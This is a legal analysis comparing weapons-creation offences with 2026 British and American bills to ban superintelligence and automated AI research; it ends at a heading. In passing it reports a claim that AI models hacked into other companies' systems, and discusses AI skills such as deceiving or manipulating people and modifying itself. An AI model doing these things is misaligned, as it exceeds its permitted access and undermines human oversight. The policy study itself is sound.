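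California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. The total could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements to customers separately. The orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties. As of the filing, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

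## Which other dangerous things is it a crime to make?

In the United States and Britain, a person who makes a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon can go to prison even if nobody uses it. US law also forbids anyone to make smallpox virus without the government's permission, whatever their purpose. These bans work because a court can recognise the forbidden thing or work out what the maker wanted it for. Both are difficult with a general-purpose AI model. A licence offence, which punishes people for doing risky work without permission, would be easier to adapt to AI.

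### Biological weapons and vaccine research

Under section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), a person who knowingly develops or produces a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" faces up to life in prison. The Code defines that phrase to include developing an agent for anything other than protection, disease prevention, genuine research or another peaceful purpose, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the maker had chosen a target. The law has to look at purpose because a laboratory can use the same anthrax culture to make a weapon or to test a vaccine, and a microbiologist who grows it for a vaccine test is not guilty under this section.

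Purpose is often hard to prove, and Congress added offences that depend on it less. Since 2001 it has been a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A jury can compare the type and amount of the agent with the project the defendant describes. It is also a crime, punishable by up to five years, to possess certain listed agents without registering. The microbiologist commits this offence if she uses anthrax in her vaccine work without registering, even if her intentions are good.

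The government can also ask a civil court to stop someone developing an agent that has no apparent peaceful justification. The developer can defeat the request by showing that the purpose is peaceful and the amount is reasonable.

The main offence in Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974, set out in section 1, is developing or producing a biological agent or toxin when no peaceful purpose can justify its type and quantity. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The section does not specify what the maker must intend. People who transfer an agent are guilty if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is likely to serve a purpose that isn't peaceful, and it is in fact likely to do so.

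In Ireland, prosecutors must prove more against someone who makes a biological agent than against someone who holds it or passes it on. Under the Law Reform Commission's text of the *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (2011), a maker is guilty only if they knowingly produce the agent for a hostile purpose. Someone who possesses or transfers it can be guilty if they are only reckless about whether it has such a purpose. British law on hacking tools also requires more proof against makers than against suppliers.

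British prosecutors have seldom used the 1974 Act. In *R v Kuntal Patel* (2014), Mr Justice Singh sentenced a woman to three years for acquiring the toxin abrin, the first sentencing under section 1 since Parliament passed it forty years earlier. Prosecutors later added a count under the Act to the murder case against Axel Rudakubana, who had attacked a children's dance class with a knife and had also made the poison ricin (ObiterJ, 2025). The Act allowed the court to punish him for making the ricin, even though it was not the murder weapon.

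### Smallpox virus

Section 175c of title 18 of the US Code comes closest to a pure ban on creation. The section makes it a crime to knowingly "produce, engineer, synthesize" or possess variola virus, which causes smallpox, except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The sentence is 25 years to life, including for attempts and conspiracies. A virologist who makes the virus at home to design a better vaccine commits the same crime as a terrorist who makes it, even if she never releases it.

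Congress justified the ban in 2004 by finding that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to make or hold the smallpox virus without government authorisation. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and only two official repositories keep the virus for research. Congress could therefore ban private work on it without disrupting an industry. The mental element is also easy to apply, because someone who synthesises a virus works from a known genetic sequence and almost certainly knows what she is making.

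The statute covers any virus that can cause human smallpox. It also covers any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor. This definition still left it unclear whether the statute covered close relatives of smallpox. The US Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that it does not cover those that occur naturally, such as cowpox and vaccinia. Vaccinia is the virus in smallpox vaccine, so the opposite conclusion could have exposed vaccine researchers to a minimum of 25 years in prison.

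### Chemical weapons

Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, so when Congress banned chemical weapons, it again made the crime depend on purpose. Section 229 of title 18 of the US Code, *Prohibited activities*, forbids anyone to knowingly develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon. Any toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The penalty is any number of years in prison, or death or life imprisonment if someone dies.

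Under this definition, whether a common substance is a chemical weapon can depend on what its owner plans to do with it. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread two toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having a baby with Bond's husband. She did this at least 24 times, hoping to give the woman a rash. The woman's only injury was a minor thumb burn, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

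An appeals court upheld her conviction, though it acknowledged that the government's reading would turn every kitchen cupboard in America into a potential chemical weapons cache. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that the statute did not cover her conduct. He relied on the division of power between the federal government and the states, which normally deal with local assaults. That reasoning would do little to help a company running a huge AI project across several states. But the case shows how broadly a definition based on purpose can be read, and that people may not learn its limits until years after their arrest.

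The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty behind section 229, gives inspectors specific ingredients to look for. According to the US Code, the schedules in the treaty's annex list ingredients that are subject to verification. An unexplained order for one of them can alert the authorities before anyone has made a weapon.

### Nuclear weapons and the 20-year comparison

The ban on nuclear weapons applies at an earlier stage of work than the others. Section 2122 of title 42 of the US Code makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, as well as to manufacture or possess one. Congress added the words about participation in 2004. An engineer who designs one component, knowing what the project is for, can probably be guilty even if the team never finishes a bomb.

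The exception is for government work, where another section of the US Code lets the President authorise the Department of Defense to make atomic weapons. Civilian nuclear power is lawful, but building or running a reactor or a plant that produces nuclear material requires a licence. Wilfully operating without one is a crime whether or not anyone wanted a bomb. It carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

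In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar describe the bill's maximum penalty of 20 years in prison as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is inaccurate for the main nuclear offence. Under the US Code's *Violation of specific sections*, anyone who breaches section 2122 must receive at least 25 years and can receive life.

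Related nuclear offences do carry a maximum sentence of 20 years. The US Code's *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials* sets that maximum for most offences of unlawfully handling nuclear material, and a neighbouring section sets it for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. Sanders and Casar don't name the statute they have in mind.

### Guns and bomb-making instructions

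British prosecutors charge making a gun separately from sharing instructions for making one. When police searched Robert Adamski's home in July 2024, they found a 3D printer running. Lady Justice May (2026), in *R v Robert Adamski*, sentenced him for two offences of possessing a prohibited firearm and four of disseminating documents that helped or encouraged others to commit terrorism. A seventh offence concerned a document he had kept.

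Making a gun can also be charged separately. In *R v Stewart, Pitzettu and Ringrose*, Mrs Justice Cutts (2025) sentenced three men for preparing acts of terrorism. One of them, Christopher Ringrose, was also convicted of manufacturing a prohibited weapon.

The firearm offence applies whatever the person plans to do with the gun, so a British hobbyist who prints a working pistol out of curiosity is guilty of possessing it. The dissemination offence requires intent to encourage or help terrorism, or recklessness about doing so. A person who posts a gun file in a group for would-be terrorists may therefore be guilty without ever owning a gun, but sending the file to a friend who shares an interest in engineering may not be an offence. US federal law is less strict about making guns, and generally allows people to build one at home for their own use without a licence.

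The main US offence of spreading instructions, section 842(p) of title 18, covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a person commits it by teaching or distributing the instructions intending that someone use them for a federal crime of violence, or by giving them to a particular person knowing that this person intends such a crime. The US Code's *Penalties* sets a maximum sentence of 20 years.

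A chemist who posts a bomb recipe online without caring who reads it commits neither version of the offence, because she doesn't intend a crime and doesn't know of anyone who plans one. Nor would a developer that publishes the weights of a model that can explain bomb-making, even if it was confident that some stranger would misuse them. Free-speech law would limit any attempt to extend the offence much further.

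### How the laws compare

| Law | What the object is | Mental element | Who is exempt | Traces left by materials | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | An agent or toxin for use as a weapon | Knowledge and a non-peaceful purpose | People with a peaceful purpose, though listed agents need registration | Few, because a small sample can be grown into more | Life |
| British biological weapons | An agent or toxin with no peaceful justification | Not stated for makers | People whose type and quantity of agent has a peaceful justification | Few | Life |
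| US smallpox virus | A virus defined by its disease and genes | Knowledge | People working under the Health Secretary | Few | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |
| US chemical weapons | A toxic chemical or ingredient with no permitted purpose | Knowledge | People with a permitted purpose; officials holding weapons for destruction | Orders for listed ingredients | Any number of years, or death if someone dies |
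| US nuclear weapons | An atomic weapon | Knowledge | People doing authorised government work | Uranium or plutonium, and large plants | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |
| US weapons instructions | Information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone commit a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | No one | Messages and copies of files | 20 years |

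Few of these laws depend on purpose alone. Where the object has many lawful uses, legislators combine purpose with type and quantity, or add a registration requirement. They leave purpose out only where private people have almost no good reason to make the object. People can learn from a good definition what they must not build, but it doesn't guarantee good enforcement, and governments have secretly broken weapons treaties.

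### What would carry over to AI?

A purpose test would cover someone who trains a model to design pathogens for terrorists. But like malware laws, it would miss the developer of a general model, whose purpose is peaceful even if the model turns out to be catastrophically dangerous. Asking whether the model's abilities have a peaceful justification would not help much, because even hacking ability can be justified for security testing.

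The smallpox approach would avoid arguments about purpose, but it needs a recognisable object. Nuclear material has particular isotopes, and smallpox has a known genome. An AI model has no single physical ingredient, and examining its weights reveals little, so a court would have to rely on tests of what the model can do. Government lawyers needed a formal opinion to settle what counts as smallpox virus, so defining "superintelligence" would cause far more disputes.

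Making knowledge part of the offence also creates a problem. The virologist knows what she is making before she starts, but a developer may learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Suppose a company trains a model to do office work and then finds that it can direct the building of its own successor. If the offence is knowingly creating such a system, the company may have gained the required knowledge only after creating it.

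Possession offences offer a partial solution. The smallpox law bans possessing the virus as well as producing it, and the British Act bans retaining an agent. A legislature could make it a crime to keep or run a forbidden model after discovering what it can do, while giving the developer a short time to report it and shut it down. The chemical weapons law offers a precedent. It exempts an otherwise innocent person who, in an emergency, holds a weapon while trying to destroy or seize it. Without a similar exemption for AI, developers would have a reason not to test their models, just as hacking law gives them a reason not to monitor them. Even with such an exemption, the law would have to require tests.

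A licence like the one for nuclear plants would suit AI better than a ban like the one on bombs. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Supporters of controls argue that governments can monitor both, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. A government could require a licence for any training run above a set amount of computing, and punish a developer that knowingly trains without one. The developer can estimate the amount before it starts, so nobody would have to predict what the model will be able to do. California's SB 53 already uses such a threshold, though it doesn't require a licence.

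This is a good reply to the claim that AI development leaves nothing to detect, but chips are less revealing than enriched uranium. The same data centre can train a dangerous model, train a harmless one or serve ordinary customers, and its electricity bill won't show which, so inspectors would need to see records of what the chips were doing. Developers are also learning to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models over time. Some dangerous changes, such as retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards, need little computing.

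Monitoring also becomes much less useful once training is over. Plutonium is hard to produce and can't be duplicated, but a thief can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage drives and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. In this respect a finished model is more like a virus, which a laboratory can grow from a small sample. A licence for large training runs would therefore need rules on securing the weights, with penalties for stealing them or passing them on.

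## What would the bills to ban superintelligence make criminal?

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, even if the developer means well and never releases the system. Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It would also punish people who let AI systems do AI research without enough human approval, whatever they are trying to build. The American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a maximum sentence of 20 years and would stop companies training large new models until a new government department has written rules for them. Neither bill has become law.

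### The British draft

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published the bill on 7 September 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons the next day.

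ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, has 42 clauses. The version that Sobel introduced seems close to it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote the later definition of superintelligence, which has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", with no change in meaning. Both articles also describe rules on precursors and a duty to seek an international ban, as in the draft. But they don't go through each offence, so details such as the penalties could have changed between May and September.

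Under clause 3, a system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system with this ability qualifies even if it never uses it.

The definition does not compare a system's abilities with human intelligence. It excludes a system that proves theorems and writes novels better than anyone alive if that system poses no threat to those authorities, though it might cover a system that can only break into computers but could shut down police communications across the country.

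A prosecution for building such a system might come too late to do any good, so the bill also restricts steps towards it, which it calls precursors. Clause 5 lists four skills:

- attacking computers
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money or credit
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

An AI system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". That includes cases where a person merely gives the system access or carries out its instructions.

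Clause 6 adds automated AI research and development, which the bill calls an "accelerant". Clause 4 would require major suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, and any supplier to report a suspected offence.

The Home Secretary would have to make regulations before the rules on skills and accelerants took effect. She could later add skills to the list if both Houses of Parliament approved. The draft seems meant to require the same approval for new accelerants, but it cites the wrong subsection. A minister could therefore widen a crime that carries a life sentence without a new Act of Parliament.

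### Intentional development

Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. The clause counts as facilitation any activity that is designed to produce a material improvement in a listed skill or that fits the description of an accelerant, so the offence can apply to people who do not want superintelligence.

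Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks by itself, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The company wants the model to get better at hacking, which is a listed skill. Once the regulations are in force, its engineers could face life imprisonment, even though every client has consented and nobody at the company is interested in superintelligence.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention exempts authorised testing, but the British bill has no equivalent. Under clause 7, the engineers also could not defend themselves against a charge of the intentional offence by showing that they meant to do good, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a by-product of research for another purpose.

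A court might look for a narrower reading because the penalty is so severe. The wording gives it little room.

### Reckless development

Clause 7 also punishes anyone who acts with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Under clause 8, this means that the risk was substantial, that the person went ahead despite it or "failed to give due consideration" to it, and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently.

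A developer who never thought about the risk can therefore be guilty. Under the Model Penal Code, that would count as negligence. English law took a similar approach to reckless damage before *R v G*.

Clause 8 would also make the risk easier to prove. It presumes that the risk was substantial if the person's activities resulted in a material improvement in a listed skill, or were "materially connected with" one. If a company trained a general model for office work and then discovered that it was far better at hacking than the previous version, the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that this brought superintelligence any closer. The clause doesn't expressly let the company rebut the presumption, although the next subsection, on a different point, does allow evidence to the contrary.

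The prosecutor would still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. This would probably be the main dispute at most trials, because general models tend to become better at hacking as they become better at writing code. If every large company had trained similar models in the same way, the defendant would have a decent argument that it acted reasonably, though a jury might decide that the whole industry had been unreasonable.

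Clause 13 would require the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and not rewarding a model for using a listed skill. Breaking these rules without a reasonable excuse would be a separate offence, punishable by a fine. A breach materially connected with the risk would also be enough to establish recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

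A court would have to consider a developer's further precautions only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence from being developed. A company that trained its model in a sealed building with no internet connection could not use this isolation to show that it wasn't reckless, because isolation manages the danger after the system exists. The company could still mention it at sentencing.

Under clause 9, deploying or operating superintelligence is an offence only if done intentionally; recklessness is not enough. The bill therefore requires less proof against people who develop a system than against people who deploy or operate it. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act does roughly the opposite with hacking tools, since a maker must intend a crime but a supplier need only believe that one is likely. The bill's approach makes sense if superintelligence is dangerous as soon as it exists,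 but less sense for a security model that is harmless unless somebody runs it.

### A separate crime of automating AI research

Clause 14, a single sentence, makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in activities falling within the description of an ASI precursor accelerant" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The only accelerant named in the draft is automated AI research and development.

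It would be enough that the defendant meant to carry out the listed activity. The prosecutor would not have to prove that they intended to build superintelligence, or even risked doing so.

Under clause 6, the objective of that activity is to enable AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". The research can include choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data, or designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the work, and no human specified or approved them before each material stage.

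Suppose a company wants a cheaper chatbot to answer questions about train times. On Friday evening its engineers tell an AI agent to find a way to shrink the model. The agent spends the weekend inventing and running experiments, and the engineers look at the results on Monday. They may have committed an offence under clause 14, because the agent chose the methods and nobody approved them in advance. If an engineer had come in to approve the plan for each stage, they probably would not have committed one.

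The chatbot is no threat to anyone, but the bill sets no minimum size or ability for the model. The bill does limit accelerants to things that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. That test seems to apply to automated AI research as a category, so a defence lawyer would have to persuade the court to apply it to the project itself.

People who automate research by accident have some protection. An engineer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and finds that it has redesigned the whole experiment, did not intend to hand over the research. The draft also describes an accelerant as an "objective", while clause 14 punishes "activities". The most natural way to reconcile them is to require that the defendant was pursuing the objective.

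The activities in clause 14 already count as facilitating superintelligence under clause 7, and the maximum penalties are the same. But clause 14 would help prosecutors because they would hardly need to mention superintelligence at trial. Developers already give AI systems part of their research work, so the clause 14 offence could affect them long before anyone comes close to building the system described in clause 3.

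### What if someone only publishes the weights?

No clause of the draft mentions publishing model weights. Whether a publisher is guilty would depend on more general wording.

Suppose the programmer downloads a powerful hacking model that a company trained abroad and, from her home in Manchester, posts a copy on a public website. She has not trained or improved any model.

If the model is powerful enough to be superintelligence under clause 3, a court could decide that posting it amounts to "deploying" it, a word the draft doesn't define. If the model isn't that powerful, a prosecutor could argue that she recklessly facilitated the development of superintelligence, because other people can now build on the model. The prosecutor might also invoke the presumption of risk by arguing that her act was "materially connected with" an improvement in hacking ability. She would reply that the improvement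 was complete before she had the file.

Her position gets worse if somebody in Britain uses the weights to automate AI research. Clause 22 treats an individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it too. She might have to prove her own innocence, whereas the ordinary English law on assisting crime would require a prosecutor to prove that she believed an offence would follow.

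If she publishes an AI agent built specifically to do AI research, clause 14 might apply to her directly, because her own objective is to enable AI systems to do such research.

A person who publishes a small translation model faces little risk of criminal liability. It is much less clear whether publishing the models that the bill is mainly about would be a crime, and the law should be clearer when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Parliament could solve the problem by adding a supply offence with its own mental element, as it did for hacking tools.

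### Penalties and personal liability

Clause 17 sets the maximum penalties for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and clause 18 extends them to automated AI research. An individual can go to prison for life. A company can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above £180 million. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £10 billion a year could be fined up to £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million a day.

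On conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of model weights, datasets, code and hardware relevant to the offence, including copies and derivatives. It must then order their destruction unless investigators need them. In practice, these orders could not affect copies that strangers abroad had already downloaded.

The offences would apply to the Crown, so government laboratories would not be exempt. US law on nuclear weapons, by contrast, bans private development but lets the government authorise its own.

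Clause 22 reaches well beyond company directors. It covers any individual who takes part in activities that "constitute or contribute to" somebody else's offence. An electrician who wires a data centre contributes to whatever a company trains there. She has a defence if she can show all of the following:

- she had no intention of taking part in activities that might amount to an offence or contribute to one
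- she could not reasonably have known that she was doing so
- she took all reasonable steps to make sure that she wasn't

Prosecutors normally have to prove guilt, but this wording seems to place the burden on the defendant. To protect the presumption of innocence, English courts sometimes interpret such wording as requiring the defendant only to produce some evidence for their claim, which the prosecutor must then disprove. The possible life sentence would give them a strong reason to do that here.

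Even on the more lenient reading, the defence mainly helps people with peripheral roles in a project. The engineers who left an agent running over the weekend can't use it, because they meant to do what they did. Never having heard of the Act wouldn't help them either. Personal liability is narrower under the British offence of making an image generator, where a director or manager is guilty of the company's offence only if they consented to it or connived in it.

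Under clause 17, judges passing sentence would have to consider the offender's role and control over the work, any precautions they took, and whether they cooperated with the authorities.

### Owning up, and work done abroad

Fear of prosecution could lead a company to keep quiet about an unexpected hacking ability in its new model. To encourage people to report such accidents, Clause 23 requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme. The scheme would protect people only if they showed that they had taken prescribed precautions. People who gave useful information about someone else's offence before becoming suspects themselves could also have their liability reduced.

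The clause leaves the most important detail, how much protection a developer gets, to regulations. The Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme. In the gap of up to three months, a developer who reported an accident could be confessing to a crime with no guaranteed protection. This risk would be smaller if the Home Secretary also waited before making the regulations on skills and automated research.

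Clause 38 limits the offences to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, so a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps must take place there. A London laboratory that designs a model but trains it on rented computers in Texas could be covered, because the design work is probably a substantial part of those steps. An executive in California who directs a project in London could also be covered. A company that does everything in California commits no offence, even if its model could overwhelm the British police.

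The draft would address that through diplomacy. Clause 32 would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, and clause 33 would require it to organise a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year.

### The American definition, before and after

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and narrowed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it on 23 September.

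The definition in Sanders and Casar's earlier summary covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to have them. The definition in the press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers a system that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains. A model that was only as good as people at a wide range of office work might have met the first definition but would not meet the second.

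The phrase about easy modification matters for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them. It is missing from the later press release, but that is weak evidence that the sponsors dropped the idea, since a press release can leave out words that are in a bill.

Both versions have an alternative test based on danger, which resembles the British one. In September's first summary, it covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The later press release adds the destruction of humanity and drops "undermining", sensibly, because people could argue that a system for producing political propaganda undermines a government.

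A system needs to meet only one of the two tests. A model that can design a pathogen could therefore qualify even if it isn't generally intelligent (Ganglani, 2026, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

### Who could go to prison under the American bill?

The sponsors' summaries mention developing and deploying superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) also lists acquiring and distributing it. If that is right, the American bill covers publication more directly than the British draft. Posting the weights of a superintelligent model online would count as distributing it, and downloading them would count as acquiring it.

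The penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, so prosecutors could charge a company that tried to build superintelligence and failed.

Tom's Guide reports that prison sentences of up to 20 years apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law. An executive who approves a forbidden training run could go to prison, and so could a programmer working alone. An ordinary employee apparently could not, at least under that provision. Ganglani thinks the researchers who build the system could in principle be liable too, but his blog post is less specific about who is covered. The British bill is stricter, because it treats everyone who takes part as an offender unless they can establish the defence.

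Recklessness may also mean something different in the two countries. Unless the American bill has its own definition, federal courts would probably acquit an executive who never considered the risk. The same executive could receive a life sentence under the British draft.

For companies, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), written before the bill's text came out, describes this as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide describes it as losing authorisation to operate and possibly forfeiting intellectual property and other assets. These could be quite different punishments, because a company that only loses permission to develop AI can still sell advertising or cloud storage.

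### The pause, and AI that builds AI

The American bill's first effect would be an immediate pause on advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

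According to the sponsors' press release, breaking the pause carries the same penalties as breaking the ban. An executive could therefore face prison for training a large model that was far from superintelligent. As with a licence based on computing, though, a developer could tell in advance whether its project was legal.

After the pause, the bill would let companies build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. A company would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

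It is less clear what the bill would do about AI that develops AI. Casar said in the press release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The release adds that the department would supervise their removal. Roll Call reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions. Stan, who cites the official section-by-section summary, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for.

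If the bill bans systems that can modify themselves, a company that finds its model can do so may already have broken the law, whereas if the bill treats self-modification as a warning sign, the company may only have to report it or train the model not to do it.

A system that modifies itself also differs from one that designs a separate successor. Casar's words cover the second, while the characteristic that Roll Call and Stan describe more naturally covers the first. Clause 14 of the British draft covers both because it applies to the research, whichever model the research is meant to improve.

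| | British bill (May 2026 draft) | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence? | A system that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | A system that exceeds people in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Which acts are crimes? | Developing it, facilitating its development, deploying it or operating it | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing it |
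| Is recklessness enough? | Yes for development, no for deployment or operation | Yes, for certain company decision-makers and for individuals outside companies |
| Can ordinary employees be guilty? | Yes, if they take part and can't establish a defence | Apparently not under the recklessness provision |
| AI that develops AI | A separate crime if humans don't approve each material stage | Restricted, but accounts differ on how |
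| Other large models | Compulsory precautions against listed skills | A pause at 10²⁵ operations, then charters and approvals |
| Publishing weights | Not mentioned, but general wording may cover it | Covered as distribution if the model is superintelligent |
| Maximum prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Maximum penalty for a company | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Dissolution |

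### Why supporters want these laws

Sobel told the Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", and compared such a system to a rogue power stationed inside Britain's data centres. In PoliticsHome, he called for AI safety to be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also said he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

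Sanders and Casar rely more on the companies' own statements. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards. It argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise, even after admitting in the summer that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. Casar complained that AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

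Some people who work on these systems agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that nobody should be taking such a gamble. Speaking for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

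In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti rejects the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have proposed, arguing that a slower route to superintelligence ends in the same danger. He also insists that a ban is not aimed at AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy. His organisation's British draft seems to conflict with this, because it could make criminals of people who build ordinary AI, including those behind the security company and the train-times chatbot.

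### Where the bills stand

The British government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

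Private members' bills, which MPs introduce without the government, rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for 13 November 2026, and the bill was unlikely to progress much further.

The American bill also lacks powerful supporters. The week it was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins". The Los Angeles Times judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for a more measured approach.

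The bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass before early January 2027.

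## Can self-improving AI be defined precisely enough for a criminal law?

The phrase "self-improving AI" is too loose to define a crime. Politicians and AI companies use it to mean different things, and they disagree about whether such AI exists. A legislature could write a clear offence, but it would have to name particular acts, such as letting AI agents start a training run that no person has approved.

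In September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, announced the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Accounts of the AI he is targeting differ. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quotes him on AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability". On television two weeks later he called it "AI that can train itself", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes a ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. Read literally, "AI that can train itself" covers AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned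 chess by playing against itself, but the Common Dreams version doesn't, because AlphaZero never changed its objective.

Khanna also said that nobody could build such AI yet. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's latest models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Khanna seems to have meant AI that can improve itself without people, while Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant AI that helps people improve it. Legislators would have to choose which of these a criminal statute covers.

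### What counts as a clear enough crime

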